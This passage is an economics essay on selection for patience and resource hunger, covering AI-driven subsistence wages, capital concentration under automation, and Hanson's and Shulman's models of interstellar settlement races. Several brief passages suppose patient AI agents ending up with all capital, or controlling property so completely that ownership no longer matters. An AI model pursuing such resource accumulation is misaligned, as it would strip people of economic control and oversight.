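A model's default discount rate matters more when owners give no instructions. Suppose someone discounts the future at 10% a year, earns a 5% return and lives off her wealth. With log utility, her wealth would fall by nearly four-fifths in 30 years. If an assistant that discounts at 4% set her spending instead, her wealth would grow by about a third. But if patient and impatient owners all leave the decision to the same model, they will save at the same rate, leaving no differences in saving for selection to act on.

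An AI's patience matters most if it can own capital and spend it on its own goals. Suppose such agents keep their goals each time they are replaced and discount the future at 0.1% a year, while the most patient humans discount it at 2%. In Becker's model, the agents would end up with all the capital and the humans with only their wages.

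## Cheap copying of minds and the return of subsistence incomes

In Becker's model, households without capital can live on their wages only while human work stays scarce. If anyone with a computer could run a worker on it, wages might fall to the cost of the computer, much as farm incomes once fell to the cost of staying alive.

### How incomes escaped subsistence

The English economist Thomas Malthus described the older process in 1798. On a fixed area of farmland, each extra worker adds less food than the one before. A better plough raises incomes for a while, but more children then survive, and the larger population brings income per person back down to its old level.

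If output depends only on land, labour and technology, then

growth of income per person = growth of productivity − land's share of income × growth of population

If land receives a third of all income and productivity rises by 0.05% a year, population growth of 0.15% a year cancels the gain in income per person. If productivity rises by 1% a year, the population must grow by 3% a year to cancel it, nearly as fast as the Amish are growing. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation raised incomes faster than population growth lowered them. Fertility then fell in rich countries, so higher incomes stopped producing larger populations.

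People can't have children much faster than the Amish do, but software has no such limit. If the number of workers doubled every year, productivity would have to rise by about 26% a year to keep incomes from falling.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected selection to eventually raise human fertility again, but thought the economy was changing too quickly for human evolution to catch up. Copying minds would let selection catch up, because a copy is ready to work as soon as someone makes it.

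### Copying until the wage equals the cost

An *upload* is a program that models a particular person's brain closely enough to act as that person would. Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living. A lender can pay for the copy's hardware and take repayment from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept, she keeps agreeing to more copies, so the wage soon falls close to the lowest that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to lower the wage this way, and copies of a single person could do much of the work.

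Hanson later developed the idea at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. He told Gizmodo that if people can make em computers quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to

hardware and running cost + training cost / number of trained copies + a small extra payoff

where the extra payoff is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

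Suppose the computer that runs one copy of a lawyer costs $35,000. If the interest rate is 10% and the computer loses 30% of its value each year, it has to earn $14,000 a year, plus $2,000 for electricity. Over 8,000 working hours a year, that comes to $2 an hour. Training the original lawyer costs $8 million, which adds 10 cents an hour when spread over a year's work by 10,000 copies. With an extra payoff of 10 cents an hour, the wage is $2.20.

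A human lawyer who used to charge $60 an hour must now charge $2.20 for the same work. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she earns $4,400 instead of $120,000. To earn the $11,000 a year she might need to live, she has to work 96 hours a week. If clients spend as much on legal work as before, they can buy 27 times as much of it, so the profession could grow while no human could make a living in it.

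Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the mechanism to digital minds in general, not just uploads. If people keep producing minds until wages equal the cost of another one, wages could fall towards the subsistence level for machines as natural resources run short. A basic income wouldn't solve this if every new mind could claim it. Suppose a fund pays $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people, and then 8 billion digital minds qualify and double in number every year. After ten years, the same fund would pay each claimant about $10 a year.

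This assumes that anyone who can pay for a copy is allowed to make one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a society could set quotas or require a bond large enough to support each new mind. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could also keep wages higher.

### Falling wages in a growing economy

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models the whole economy, rather than one job as in the lawyer example. In his model, ordinary computers make human workers more productive, but intelligent machines can replace those workers. As long as intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors keep adding them until a worker and a computer that cost the same earn the same return. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years.

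In his numerical example, the economy grows at 4.3% a year before this point and 45% a year afterwards. Over the next ten years, a wage of $60 an hour would fall to about $1.90, while total output would rise about 90-fold. Someone who began the decade earning $1,000 a year from investments and kept the same share of all capital would end it earning about $90,000 a year.

Human incomes can therefore rise while human wages collapse. Bryan Caplan, an economist who often disagrees with Hanson, reports on Econlib that they both expect wages to fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, while humans go on consuming well above that level. Bostrom is gloomier, suggesting in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18* that most humans in a Malthusian economy of machines might be idle and very poor, living on small savings or state subsidies. The two views differ mainly in how much capital people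 own when their wages fall, and how much of it they keep.

Hanson's result also depends on whether people want some services only from other humans. If 5% of output still goes to human labour, wages rise with the economy instead of falling, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a version of the model where computers take over one type of job at a time, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, because each computer makes workers in the remaining jobs more valuable. Rising wages today are therefore consistent with his forecast but don't support it.

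### What a falling labour share does to impatient households

In the earlier two-household economy, the impatient household received half of all wages and nothing else. The table shows what happens as labour's share of income falls, if both households still do the same amount of work.

| Labour's share | Patient household | Impatient household | Growth in output needed to keep wages level |
|---|---|---|---|
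| 70% | 65% | 35% | none |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 1.4-fold |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 3.5-fold |
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 70-fold |

As labour's share of income approaches zero, the patient household's share approaches 100%, even without lending. The impatient household may still be better off than before if output grows enough.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would push real economies in this direction. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because as people saved more, the return on capital usually fell fast enough to stop capital's share of income from growing. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a good substitute for labour, at least in the American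 economy.

Full automation would remove this correction. If robots can do everything workers can, additional capital no longer needs additional workers to be productive, so its return needn't fall much. The economy then resembles Hayashi's case of a constant interest rate, in which the fastest-growing fortune eventually becomes far larger than the rest. Investment returns and willingness to take risks then matter as well as patience.

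Trammell and Patel expect the winners to be those who start out richest, save the most, balance growth against the risk of ruin and can bind their heirs to save and invest the same way. Binding heirs matters more when there are no wages, because a family that has spent its fortune can't earn another. If a family loses 99% of its wealth and then saves like everyone else, it stays 99% behind. Even if its wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than other people's, catching up would take 230 years.

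Ownership is already very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and small investors usually can't buy into them. Poorer countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with underused labour. Trammell and Patel credit this point to Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021).

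Trammell and Patel reject Kaufmann's forecast that groups with high birth rates will come to dominate the world, but they add that this could happen if governments permanently capped the gap between the highest incomes and the median. A tax that stops selection for saving might therefore strengthen selection for fertility.

### Whether labour's share would reach zero

Replying in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow forever relative to labour. Capital keeps growing only while its return covers both its loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. Fast progress raises the required return by making equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want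 3%, another machine must earn 33% of its price each year to be worth buying, however many machines already exist.

This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because machines often lose value when equally good new ones become cheaper. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and the price of an equally good one falls by 30% a year. The robot must earn $33,000 in its first year, but one bought ten years later costs about $2,800 and must earn only about $930 in its first year. Hanson's growth model includes this loss of value, and growth in the model still speeds up. Albrecht has a stronger argument that land or some other scarce input could stop capital from growing. People might also keep preferring human services, which would prevent machines from being perfect substitutes for human workers.

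If capital's share stopped at 80%, one of the levels Albrecht considers, the impatient household would still receive 10% of income, less than a third of what it received at first.

Albrecht also challenges Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they build less capital, and workers' wages fall. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it would still be worthwhile. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that are false or even absurd. One assumption in this debate is that human owners will keep control of their property.

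### The dispute over subsistence wages

Wages don't have to fall when labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a fall in labour's share is more likely to raise wages than lower them. In their model, wages peak at a certain labour share, and automation raises wages when the actual share is above that level. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would lower labour's share and greatly speed up growth, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

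Matthew Barnett takes a more pessimistic view in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He estimates about a one in three chance that it will push human wages below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

In the short run, he thinks AIs could multiply faster than the factories and railways they need, so each extra worker would add little output. Rapid innovation could prevent this, and he thinks wages may well rise at first. But innovation can't continue forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the fixed supply of land and energy will push wages down as the number of AIs grows. In the old Malthusian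 economy, hunger stopped the fall in wages by reducing the number of workers. AIs might need less energy than people to do the same work, so wages could keep falling below what people need to live.

The disagreement is largely about that fixed supply. Autor and Kausik assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Barnett's long-run argument assumes that nobody can double land and energy. Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at about 5%. If it stayed at 5% and technology stood still, doubling all labour and capital would lower wages by only 3.4%, and lowering them by 90% would take 66 doublings. If the share were a third, as in the farming example, ten doublings would be enough. The share probably wouldn't stay at 5% through 66 doublings, which would make the stock of labour and capital more than 10¹⁹ times as large. Trammell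 and Patel expect it to rise towards 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think it could stay low for a long time.

People often reply to forecasts like Barnett's that humans will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning a task where using an AI would sacrifice more output elsewhere than using a human would. Barnett answers that this guarantees some gain from trade but not a living wage. The human lawyer in the example can always find work at $2.20 an hour. She could charge more if computers were so scarce that each could earn $200 an hour designing drugs, because nobody would then use one to draft contracts for $2.20. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages much better while computers are scarce than after people have built enough for every job.

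Current evidence can't settle the matter. Labour's share of American gross domestic income fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reprinted in Dissident Voice's *Mr. Ip and the Wall Street Journal Discover Wealth Inequality* (2026). At that average pace, the share would take about 350 years to reach zero. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. But the share began to fall decades before such agents existed, so only a clear acceleration would point to AI.

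Running costs are already low compared with professional wages. In 2025, cloud companies rented out a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. But an hour on a chip can't be compared directly with an hour of a lawyer's work, because one chip can serve many users at once, while a hard task may need several chips and a person to check the result. A better test would compare the full cost of finishing the same job, including corrections, with and without a human.

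Even if Barnett is right about wages, people could still live on investments, welfare or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they would. At a 5% return, the lawyer would need $220,000 in savings to cover her $11,000 a year. The quarter of Americans without wealth would depend on other people's decisions to provide welfare or charity.

### Who gains from copying

Which values spread depends on who owns the copies. If uploads own themselves, Hanson expects that the first to multiply will be capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard or short. Over more rounds of copying, selection should favour those whose copies earn the highest long-run return. Suppose a copy works 8,000 hours a year and costs $2.10 an hour to train and run. An upload who likes company and makes copies that earn only $2.00 an hour loses $800 a year on each, and has to stop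 when her savings run out. If copies would earn $2.20 an hour, an upload who refuses to copy herself gives up $800 a year for each copy she could have made.

A copy is itself an investment, so the upload who invests best can also afford the most copies. Selection through markets and selection through births, which can oppose each other in human families, would therefore favour the same uploads. Hanson predicts that uploads who copy themselves just because they like having copies will end up with fewer copies and less wealth than their competitors. He also expects selection to favour those who see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party.

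Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), asks why employers wouldn't copy only the most docile people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Employers seem likely to do this if they choose whom to copy and keep the profits. The copies would then have no wealth to reinvest, and any selection for patience or resource hunger would act on the employers who own them.

Owners of hardware don't necessarily gain much from low wages, because anyone can build more computers, and competition limits their return to roughly the interest rate plus depreciation. Owners of land and energy, by contrast, can charge more as the number of copies grows. An owner needs no special patience to collect that rent, but an impatient one is more likely to sell the land and spend the money.

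One reader replied to Trammell and Patel that AIs, rather than humans, will probably end up with the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AIs will understand better than human investors do. That would require AIs to own property, or to control it so completely that legal ownership no longer mattered.

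## Hanson's model of a race to settle space

Energy becomes more valuable when minds are easy to copy, and most of the energy that nobody owns comes from other stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to claim that energy. He argued that if the race goes on long enough, the settlers at the front will behave as if they wanted above all to stay there. He didn't try to guess what future settlers would actually want.

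### The rules of the race

Space in the model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as star systems. A seed is a craft that carries everything needed to start a colony. Once it lands, it turns local material into mines, factories and power stations, which build more of the same. Eventually the colony launches its own seeds towards systems farther out. Many fail on the way because of internal faults or collisions with dust.

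The first seed to reach an unclaimed system takes it. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce an earlier claim against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Colonists have different values, so they make different choices about how long to stay at a system, how many seeds to launch, how fast and sturdy to make them, and how far to send them. Each colony is free to follow its own preferences, and its descendants mostly share them. Everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving.

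Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that a few colonists are enough to fill an empty niche, even if everyone else stays at home. He added that even people absorbed in virtual reality would probably want more matter and energy to run better computers.

### Growth from one system to the next

Hanson calculates how many successful seeds a colony can expect to deliver to systems one hop farther out:

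G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, after paying for the launching equipment, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. R rises with the time spent at the system, C rises with the speed and sturdiness of the seeds, and A rises with the distance.

A colony can increase G by staying longer or by choosing a nearer target, but if it does, its lineage advances more slowly. The strategy that wins at the settlement frontier is the one with the highest average speed,

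distance per hop / (time at the system + flight time)

for which G is at least 1.

Suppose seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and nine in ten of those still flying fail in every 10 light-years. A colony starts slowly, grows fastest in its second century and then begins to exhaust its star system. The table shows the farthest target a colony can choose if, on average, one seed is to survive the trip.

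| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance | Flight time | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 light-years | 100 years | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 300 years | 6.0% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 400 years | 5.7% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 43 light-years | 430 years | 5.2% |

The best strategy is to launch after 200 years and aim 30 light-years ahead. A reckless lineage could launch its 1,000 seeds at targets 40 light-years away and average 6.7% of light speed. But it would leave only one successor for every ten colonies, so after five hops it would have one colony for every 100,000 it started with.

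A cautious lineage could choose hops of only 20 light-years. Ten of its seeds would survive, so it would multiply tenfold with each hop, but it would average only 5% of light speed. By the time the fastest lineage had gone 30,000 light-years, the cautious one would be 5,000 light-years behind, and others would already own the best systems ahead of it.

For the same reason, no slower strategy lasts at the edge. If colonies there have more than one successor on average, some can give up part of that growth for speed by leaving a little earlier or aiming a little farther. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until colonies at the edge average only one successor each.

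A lineage that falls behind at the frontier can therefore be large and prosperous and still get none of the best new systems. In the earlier formula for unequal growth, by contrast, patient and impatient savers both keep growing and only their shares diverge.

### What the frontier rewards

At the edge, then, each colony has one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launches. Similarly, a wild plant may scatter thousands of seeds, but on average only one grows up to replace it.

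Hardiness is extremely valuable when losses are this heavy. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk at each point along the way raises that to one in a million. Hanson concludes that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are twice as hardy again. In the numerical case, where one seed in 1,000 survives, a seed twice as hardy would be worth about 32 ordinary ones.

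Frontier colonists also wait to launch until growth at their system begins to slow. Hanson proves this for seeds that face a constant risk per unit of distance. If our descendants had these colonists' preferences, they would stay in the solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow.

Hanson shows that in a steadily advancing wave, the frontier selects for colonists with unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. In the numerical case, the edge moves 60 light-years every 1,000 years, so colonists there value a landing 60 light-years farther out in 1,000 years as much as a landing today at their current location. Their discount rate for such returns is zero. This fits Hansson and Stuart's finding that selection favours a discount rate equal to the population growth rate, because each colony at the edge only replaces itself and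 the population there does not grow.

The same colonists are impatient about anything that falls behind the wave. A lineage whose seed lands a year late can catch up if the new colony launches its own seeds a year early, but it will then have about 3.5% fewer seeds. A landing at a given system therefore loses about 3.5% of its value for each year of delay, or half in 20 years. Colonists would strip a system to launch seeds sooner, even if using it carefully would yield far more over a million years.

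Hanson's model gives a reason for patience and expansion to occur in the same agents, which the arguments about saving and conquest did not. But it favors patience only when that patience is directed at expansion. A university endowment that never claimed land would do badly at the frontier, however low its discount rate, while a farmer who exhausts a field and moves on might do well if he also planned many centuries of moves ahead.

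Like the earlier agents that computed digits of pi, colonists could want expansion only as a means to another goal. They would have to postpone that goal for as long as they stayed at the edge.

### What the wave leaves behind

Even with the best strategy, lineages that have bad luck fall a little farther behind the edge with each generation. They arrive to find many systems occupied, so they try poorer ones and stay longer at each before launching. If their seeds are no hardier than before, they send more of them at lower speeds.

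Colonists behind the wave who keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after it instead of settling down. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the wave, and those few to leave as soon as they can. He also finds that they will not accept growth below a minimum rate, which is about 3.5% a year in the numerical case. So they would ignore a swarm of solar collectors that took a century to double its output, however much energy it would eventually gather.

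The wave leaves behind a large, quiet region with many resources still in it. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the tree trunks. He suggests that a past wave of alien settlers might therefore be consistent with a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light.

The frontier colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* take the resources that can quickly become more seeds and abandon the rest, so the paper does not show that resource-hungry agents will end up holding nearly everything. Hanson says the most serious gap in his analysis may be that slower settlers with different values could follow and use what the first wave left. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave that starts from the same place and moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed will have covered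 less than half the volume at any given time. But it might still get most of the resources within that volume, because the first wave leaves behind starlight and most of each star's mass, among other things.

At higher speeds, the race could use up more resources. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines societies that live aboard probes moving close to the speed of light and gather fuel from the space around them. The fastest would reach new matter first and burn much of it to maintain their speed. One commenter doubts that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would be worth the energy. For a probe of the same mass, reaching 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99%. But over a billion light-years, the faster probe would gain a lead of about nine million light-years.

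### Life at the frontier

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's 2008 chapter about the year one million, describes the same race without equations. "Hardscrapple" is his word for a tough life without luxuries. He doesn't expect idle gods who spend their power on whims, because any colony that spent much on luxuries would launch fewer seeds or launch them later. The seeds might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, but they would not carry human crews. He thinks frontier colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, as people living at subsistence have done.

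Colonists at the edge also tolerate a high chance of losing any one seed, because such losses average out across a wide frontier. Those who have fallen behind seek risk, and would give up a seed of medium speed for a gamble between a very fast one and a very slow one, since only a very fast seed can return them to the front. A very intense race might even favour close cooperation, with related colonies keeping outsiders away from their path and making sure that their own seeds don't aim for the same system.

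Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, since even if he is right, the other 95% might live quite differently. He offers the model mainly as a clear baseline for comparing other futures.

Any selection on values needs variation and inheritance, but the argument also requires many generations of settlement. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) object in *Eternity in six hours* that there may be very few, because probes sent straight to distant galaxies could settle nearly every star within two or three generations.

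### Who keeps the settled systems

Hanson assumes in the chapter that conquering even a moderately developed system uses up far more resources than the conqueror could gain, however patient he is. An invader has to carry his forces between the stars, while the defenders can use everything around them. Long-range weapons might destroy a system with less effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources.

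Assadi lists a strong defence advantage of this kind as something that can stop competition from deciding the future. However, it stops selection by conquest only among systems that already have owners. It intensifies competition at the frontier, at least while unclaimed systems remain. Getting to a system first matters even more if the first arrival can keep it forever.

The choice to stay behind also matters. Hanson points out that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while giving a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who give up the race. If each colony could launch 1,000 seeds but kept back one seed's worth of resources for settlers, the lineage's numbers at the edge would fall by 0.1% with each hop, relative to a lineage that launched everything. They would halve about every 21,000 light-years, roughly a fifth of the way across the Milky Way. If the lineage left settlers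 at only one system in a hundred, its numbers would halve about every two million light-years.

Even a few settled systems can later send seeds to the deserted ones around them. The region behind the wave then fills up, instead of staying as empty as the 1998 paper suggests, and its owners can repel later arrivals. Each lineage's share of the region depends on how common it was at the edge and how often it left settlers. If two lineages were equally common at the edge but one left settlers ten times as often, the other would start with only about a tenth as many settled systems.

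This is a problem for the strongest form of the claim, because nearly all settled space lies behind the frontier. The people there descend from frontier colonists and may keep some of their habits. But by staying behind, they went against the selection that shaped their ancestors, so Hanson thinks their strategies could be somewhat arbitrary. He leaves open how local competition would affect them afterwards.

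### When the race could still be stopped

If every colonist had nearly the same values and worked to keep others from changing theirs, colonization could be as slow as they wished. Hanson thinks the crucial period for such coordination begins when interstellar settlement first becomes possible. The economy near Earth can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun colonists who left without permission, but only while it is still growing or innovating rapidly.

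Once colonists have left, distance protects them. Neither threats nor rewards from the centre can travel faster than light, and a colony can dodge a long-range weapon by moving unpredictably. Once enough colonists with varied values are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody can bring the frontier back under control. Frontier colonists prefer to leave when growth at home slows, which is also when it becomes harder to stop them.

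### Paying for the first mission

Someone also has to supply the energy to launch the first seeds. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 35-tonne probe, launched at half the speed of light, that carries enough fission fuel to stop at its destination. Launching it takes about 10²¹ joules if the launcher wastes half its energy. A swarm of collectors that captured a third of the light from a star like the Sun would gather about 4 trillion times as much energy in a year.

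Sending that energy home would be wasteful, but a colony could use it for research and computation and transmit the results. Suppose those results are worth only a millionth of the energy the colony collects, and the investors count only the first year's results. The mission would still return about 4 million times what it cost. The longest delay that investors would accept is then

delay = log(4 million) / discount rate

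where log is the natural logarithm. The table allows 50 years to build the collectors, two years of flight per light-year and one more for the signal to return.

| Discount rate | Longest acceptable delay | Farthest target worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 years | 35 light-years |
| 3% | 510 years | 150 light-years |
| 1% | 1,500 years | 490 light-years |
| 0.1% | 15,000 years | 5,100 light-years |

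Investors would therefore not need much patience to fund a mission to a nearby star, if the technology existed and the colony honoured its debts. Greater patience mainly lets investors fund more distant missions, and one whose discount rate is a tenth as high can fund missions about ten times as far away. But expansion could continue without them if each new colony paid for the next short mission.

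Fast growth or wealth taxes at home could deter even patient investors from funding distant colonies. If a robot economy doubled every year, investors could earn about 69% a year, compounded continuously, without leaving the solar system, and even a return of 4 million times the investment would be worth waiting only 22 years for. They would do better to wait until growth at home slowed, when Hanson's frontier colonists would also leave. If governments took 2% of all wealth each year, an investor who discounted at 0.1% would have to act as if the rate were 2.1%, which would reduce the farthest target worth paying for from 5,100 light-years to about 225.

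The greater difficulty is earning investors a return from a distant colony. If the colony trades with everyone on equal terms, its investors gain no more than people who contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let others fund it. A large government might fund it anyway, and so might people who want to travel there or who value settlement for its own sake. People with expansionist final values would then have an advantage over investors who care only about the return.

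Selection at the frontier would also work against colonies that sent resources back to their investors. If each colony in a lineage sends home a tenth of the resources it could have spent on seeds, the lineage shrinks by 10% with each hop relative to lineages that send nothing, and halves about every 200 light-years. Investors might do better to rely on settlers who stay behind, since they no longer compete at the frontier and can send research home without being selected against.

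## How much selection the reachable universe allows

Small differences between lineages at a settlement frontier compound with each new settlement, so selection grows stronger the farther the frontier moves. But the reachable universe is finite, and Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that it is too small for the most wasteful settlers to win.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and they create much less welfare, or even create suffering. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and create the good lives afterwards.

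### Racing first and spending later

A Eudaimonian probe has to carry instructions for what to do after the race. Shulman thinks these might add one part in a billion to its files, because it already needs so much information about navigation and manufacturing. Since the files are a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

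At close to light speed, that is a lead of about four days. The Locusts would still reach every system first if both sides started from the same place and kept to a perfect schedule. Shulman expects chance to matter far more, because probes hit debris and the distances between stars vary. If each side's arrival times typically vary by about a year, a four-day lead raises the Locusts' chance of reaching a given system first from 50% to about 50.3%.

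In an infinite universe, even this penalty would eventually ruin the Eudaimonians. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would make up that distance after travelling 10 trillion light-years. They would later surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond. But our universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster. Past a certain distance, even light leaving here today will never reach a galaxy. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts that distance at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Over that distance, the Locusts would gain 0.015 light-years on the Eudaimonians.

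A larger penalty would matter much more. If burning a galaxy made locusts 1% faster, as Carlsmith supposes, they would be about 100 million light-years ahead after 10 billion light-years. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources, as long as they claimed more than they burned. They would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out, because they would have nothing left to gain. So his argument works if burning resources adds little speed, or if the added speed is worth the resources burned for both sides.

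Hanson replied that patient colonists who held much of the early frontier could indeed end up with much of what remained unburned, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

Shulman also thinks that probes could preserve their goals far better than living things preserve their genes, because a computer can compare several copies of the same file. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, and the probe uses the version that most copies share, the chance of an error there falls to about three in a trillion.

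One commenter objected that if even one lineage lost the goal of creating happiness and spread better as a result, its descendants could take over the frontier. He also doubted that anyone would spend resources giving probes a goal that didn't benefit them. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take an enormous joint effort, and that few people would support Locusts. The worry about lost goals is harder to dismiss, because even if error correction keeps the wording of an instruction intact for a billion years, a colony clever enough to build an industrial economy may still come to interpret it differently.

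### Thousands of short hops or a few long ones

How far goals drift and how much selection can act on that drift depend on the number of generations between the first launch and the last settled star. Hanson's frontier advances by short hops, so it goes through many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from one solar system directly at every reachable galaxy, which would require fewer. A probe coasts for most of the journey, so reaching a distant galaxy takes more time than reaching a near one, but hardly any more energy.

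Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to stop it on arrival. The last column of the table shows how long a swarm of collectors capturing a third of the Sun's light would take to power all the launches.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for stopping | Farthest reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power the launches |
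|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design. At 99% of light speed, their formula gives about 31 probes per galaxy at the greatest distance, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, it would give about 700 trillion.

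If direct launches work, selection has very few generations in which to act. A trait that gives a lineage 1% more successors in each generation produces a 3% advantage after three generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 30 light-years takes about 3,300 generations, enough for that advantage to compound to a factor of about 250 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that their method gives settlers no tendency to evolve towards wasting resources, and that the civilisation launching the probes could control the result more easily.

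But a single round of competition can still decide who gets everything. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place with the same technology. The richer group can use more energy to launch the same probes at the same targets, and so arrive first everywhere. It wins because of its wealth at launch. Its values matter only if they helped it get rich, as a low discount rate might have.

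A comment on Carlsmith's talk suggests that a rush to launch could also put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. Sandberg's arithmetic makes this less worrying for long journeys, at least while technology is still improving. Over a billion light-years, a group that waits 1,000 years breaks even if its probes then travel faster by a millionth of the speed of light. Waiting is riskier if rivals use the time to seize nearby resources.

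Seizing nearby resources can be the best way to reach distant ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The group with the other 20% would take 361 years if it also launched immediately, but only 214 if it first settled nearby systems and pooled their resources for a faster launch. Stopping also lets a probe travel farther between galaxies. At half the speed of light, a probe that stops to relaunch every billion years gets 86% farther than one that never stops. The best strategy may therefore involve more generations than Armstrong and Sandberg's two or three, though probably far fewer than Hanson's thousands.

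### What extra speed costs

Even with few generations, settlers could waste a great deal in trying to arrive first. The energy needed to bring a probe of mass m to speed v is

energy = (γ − 1) × mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The quantity mc² is the energy from converting the probe's entire mass. As v approaches c, γ rises without limit, while the time left to save shrinks towards zero. The table ignores the expansion of the universe.

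| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy (multiples of mc²) | Years behind a light beam after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 1 billion |
| 80% | 0.67 | 250 million |
| 99% | 6.1 | 10 million |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1 million |
| 99.99% | 70 | 100,000 |

The probe also has to carry its own braking fuel, which makes it much heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping the 30-gram machine from 99% of light speed takes a 3.2-kilogram probe with an antimatter rocket. With a fission rocket, the probe would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

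Diminishing returns don't by themselves stop a race in which the first arrival takes everything. Suppose a group can turn matter entirely into energy. If it burns 90% of its resources to launch probes made from the rest, the probes travel at 99.5% of light speed, by Sandberg's formula. If it burns 99%, they travel at 99.995%, but it can launch only a tenth as many. Over a billion light-years the faster probes arrive about 5 million years earlier, which may well seem worth having fewer of them.

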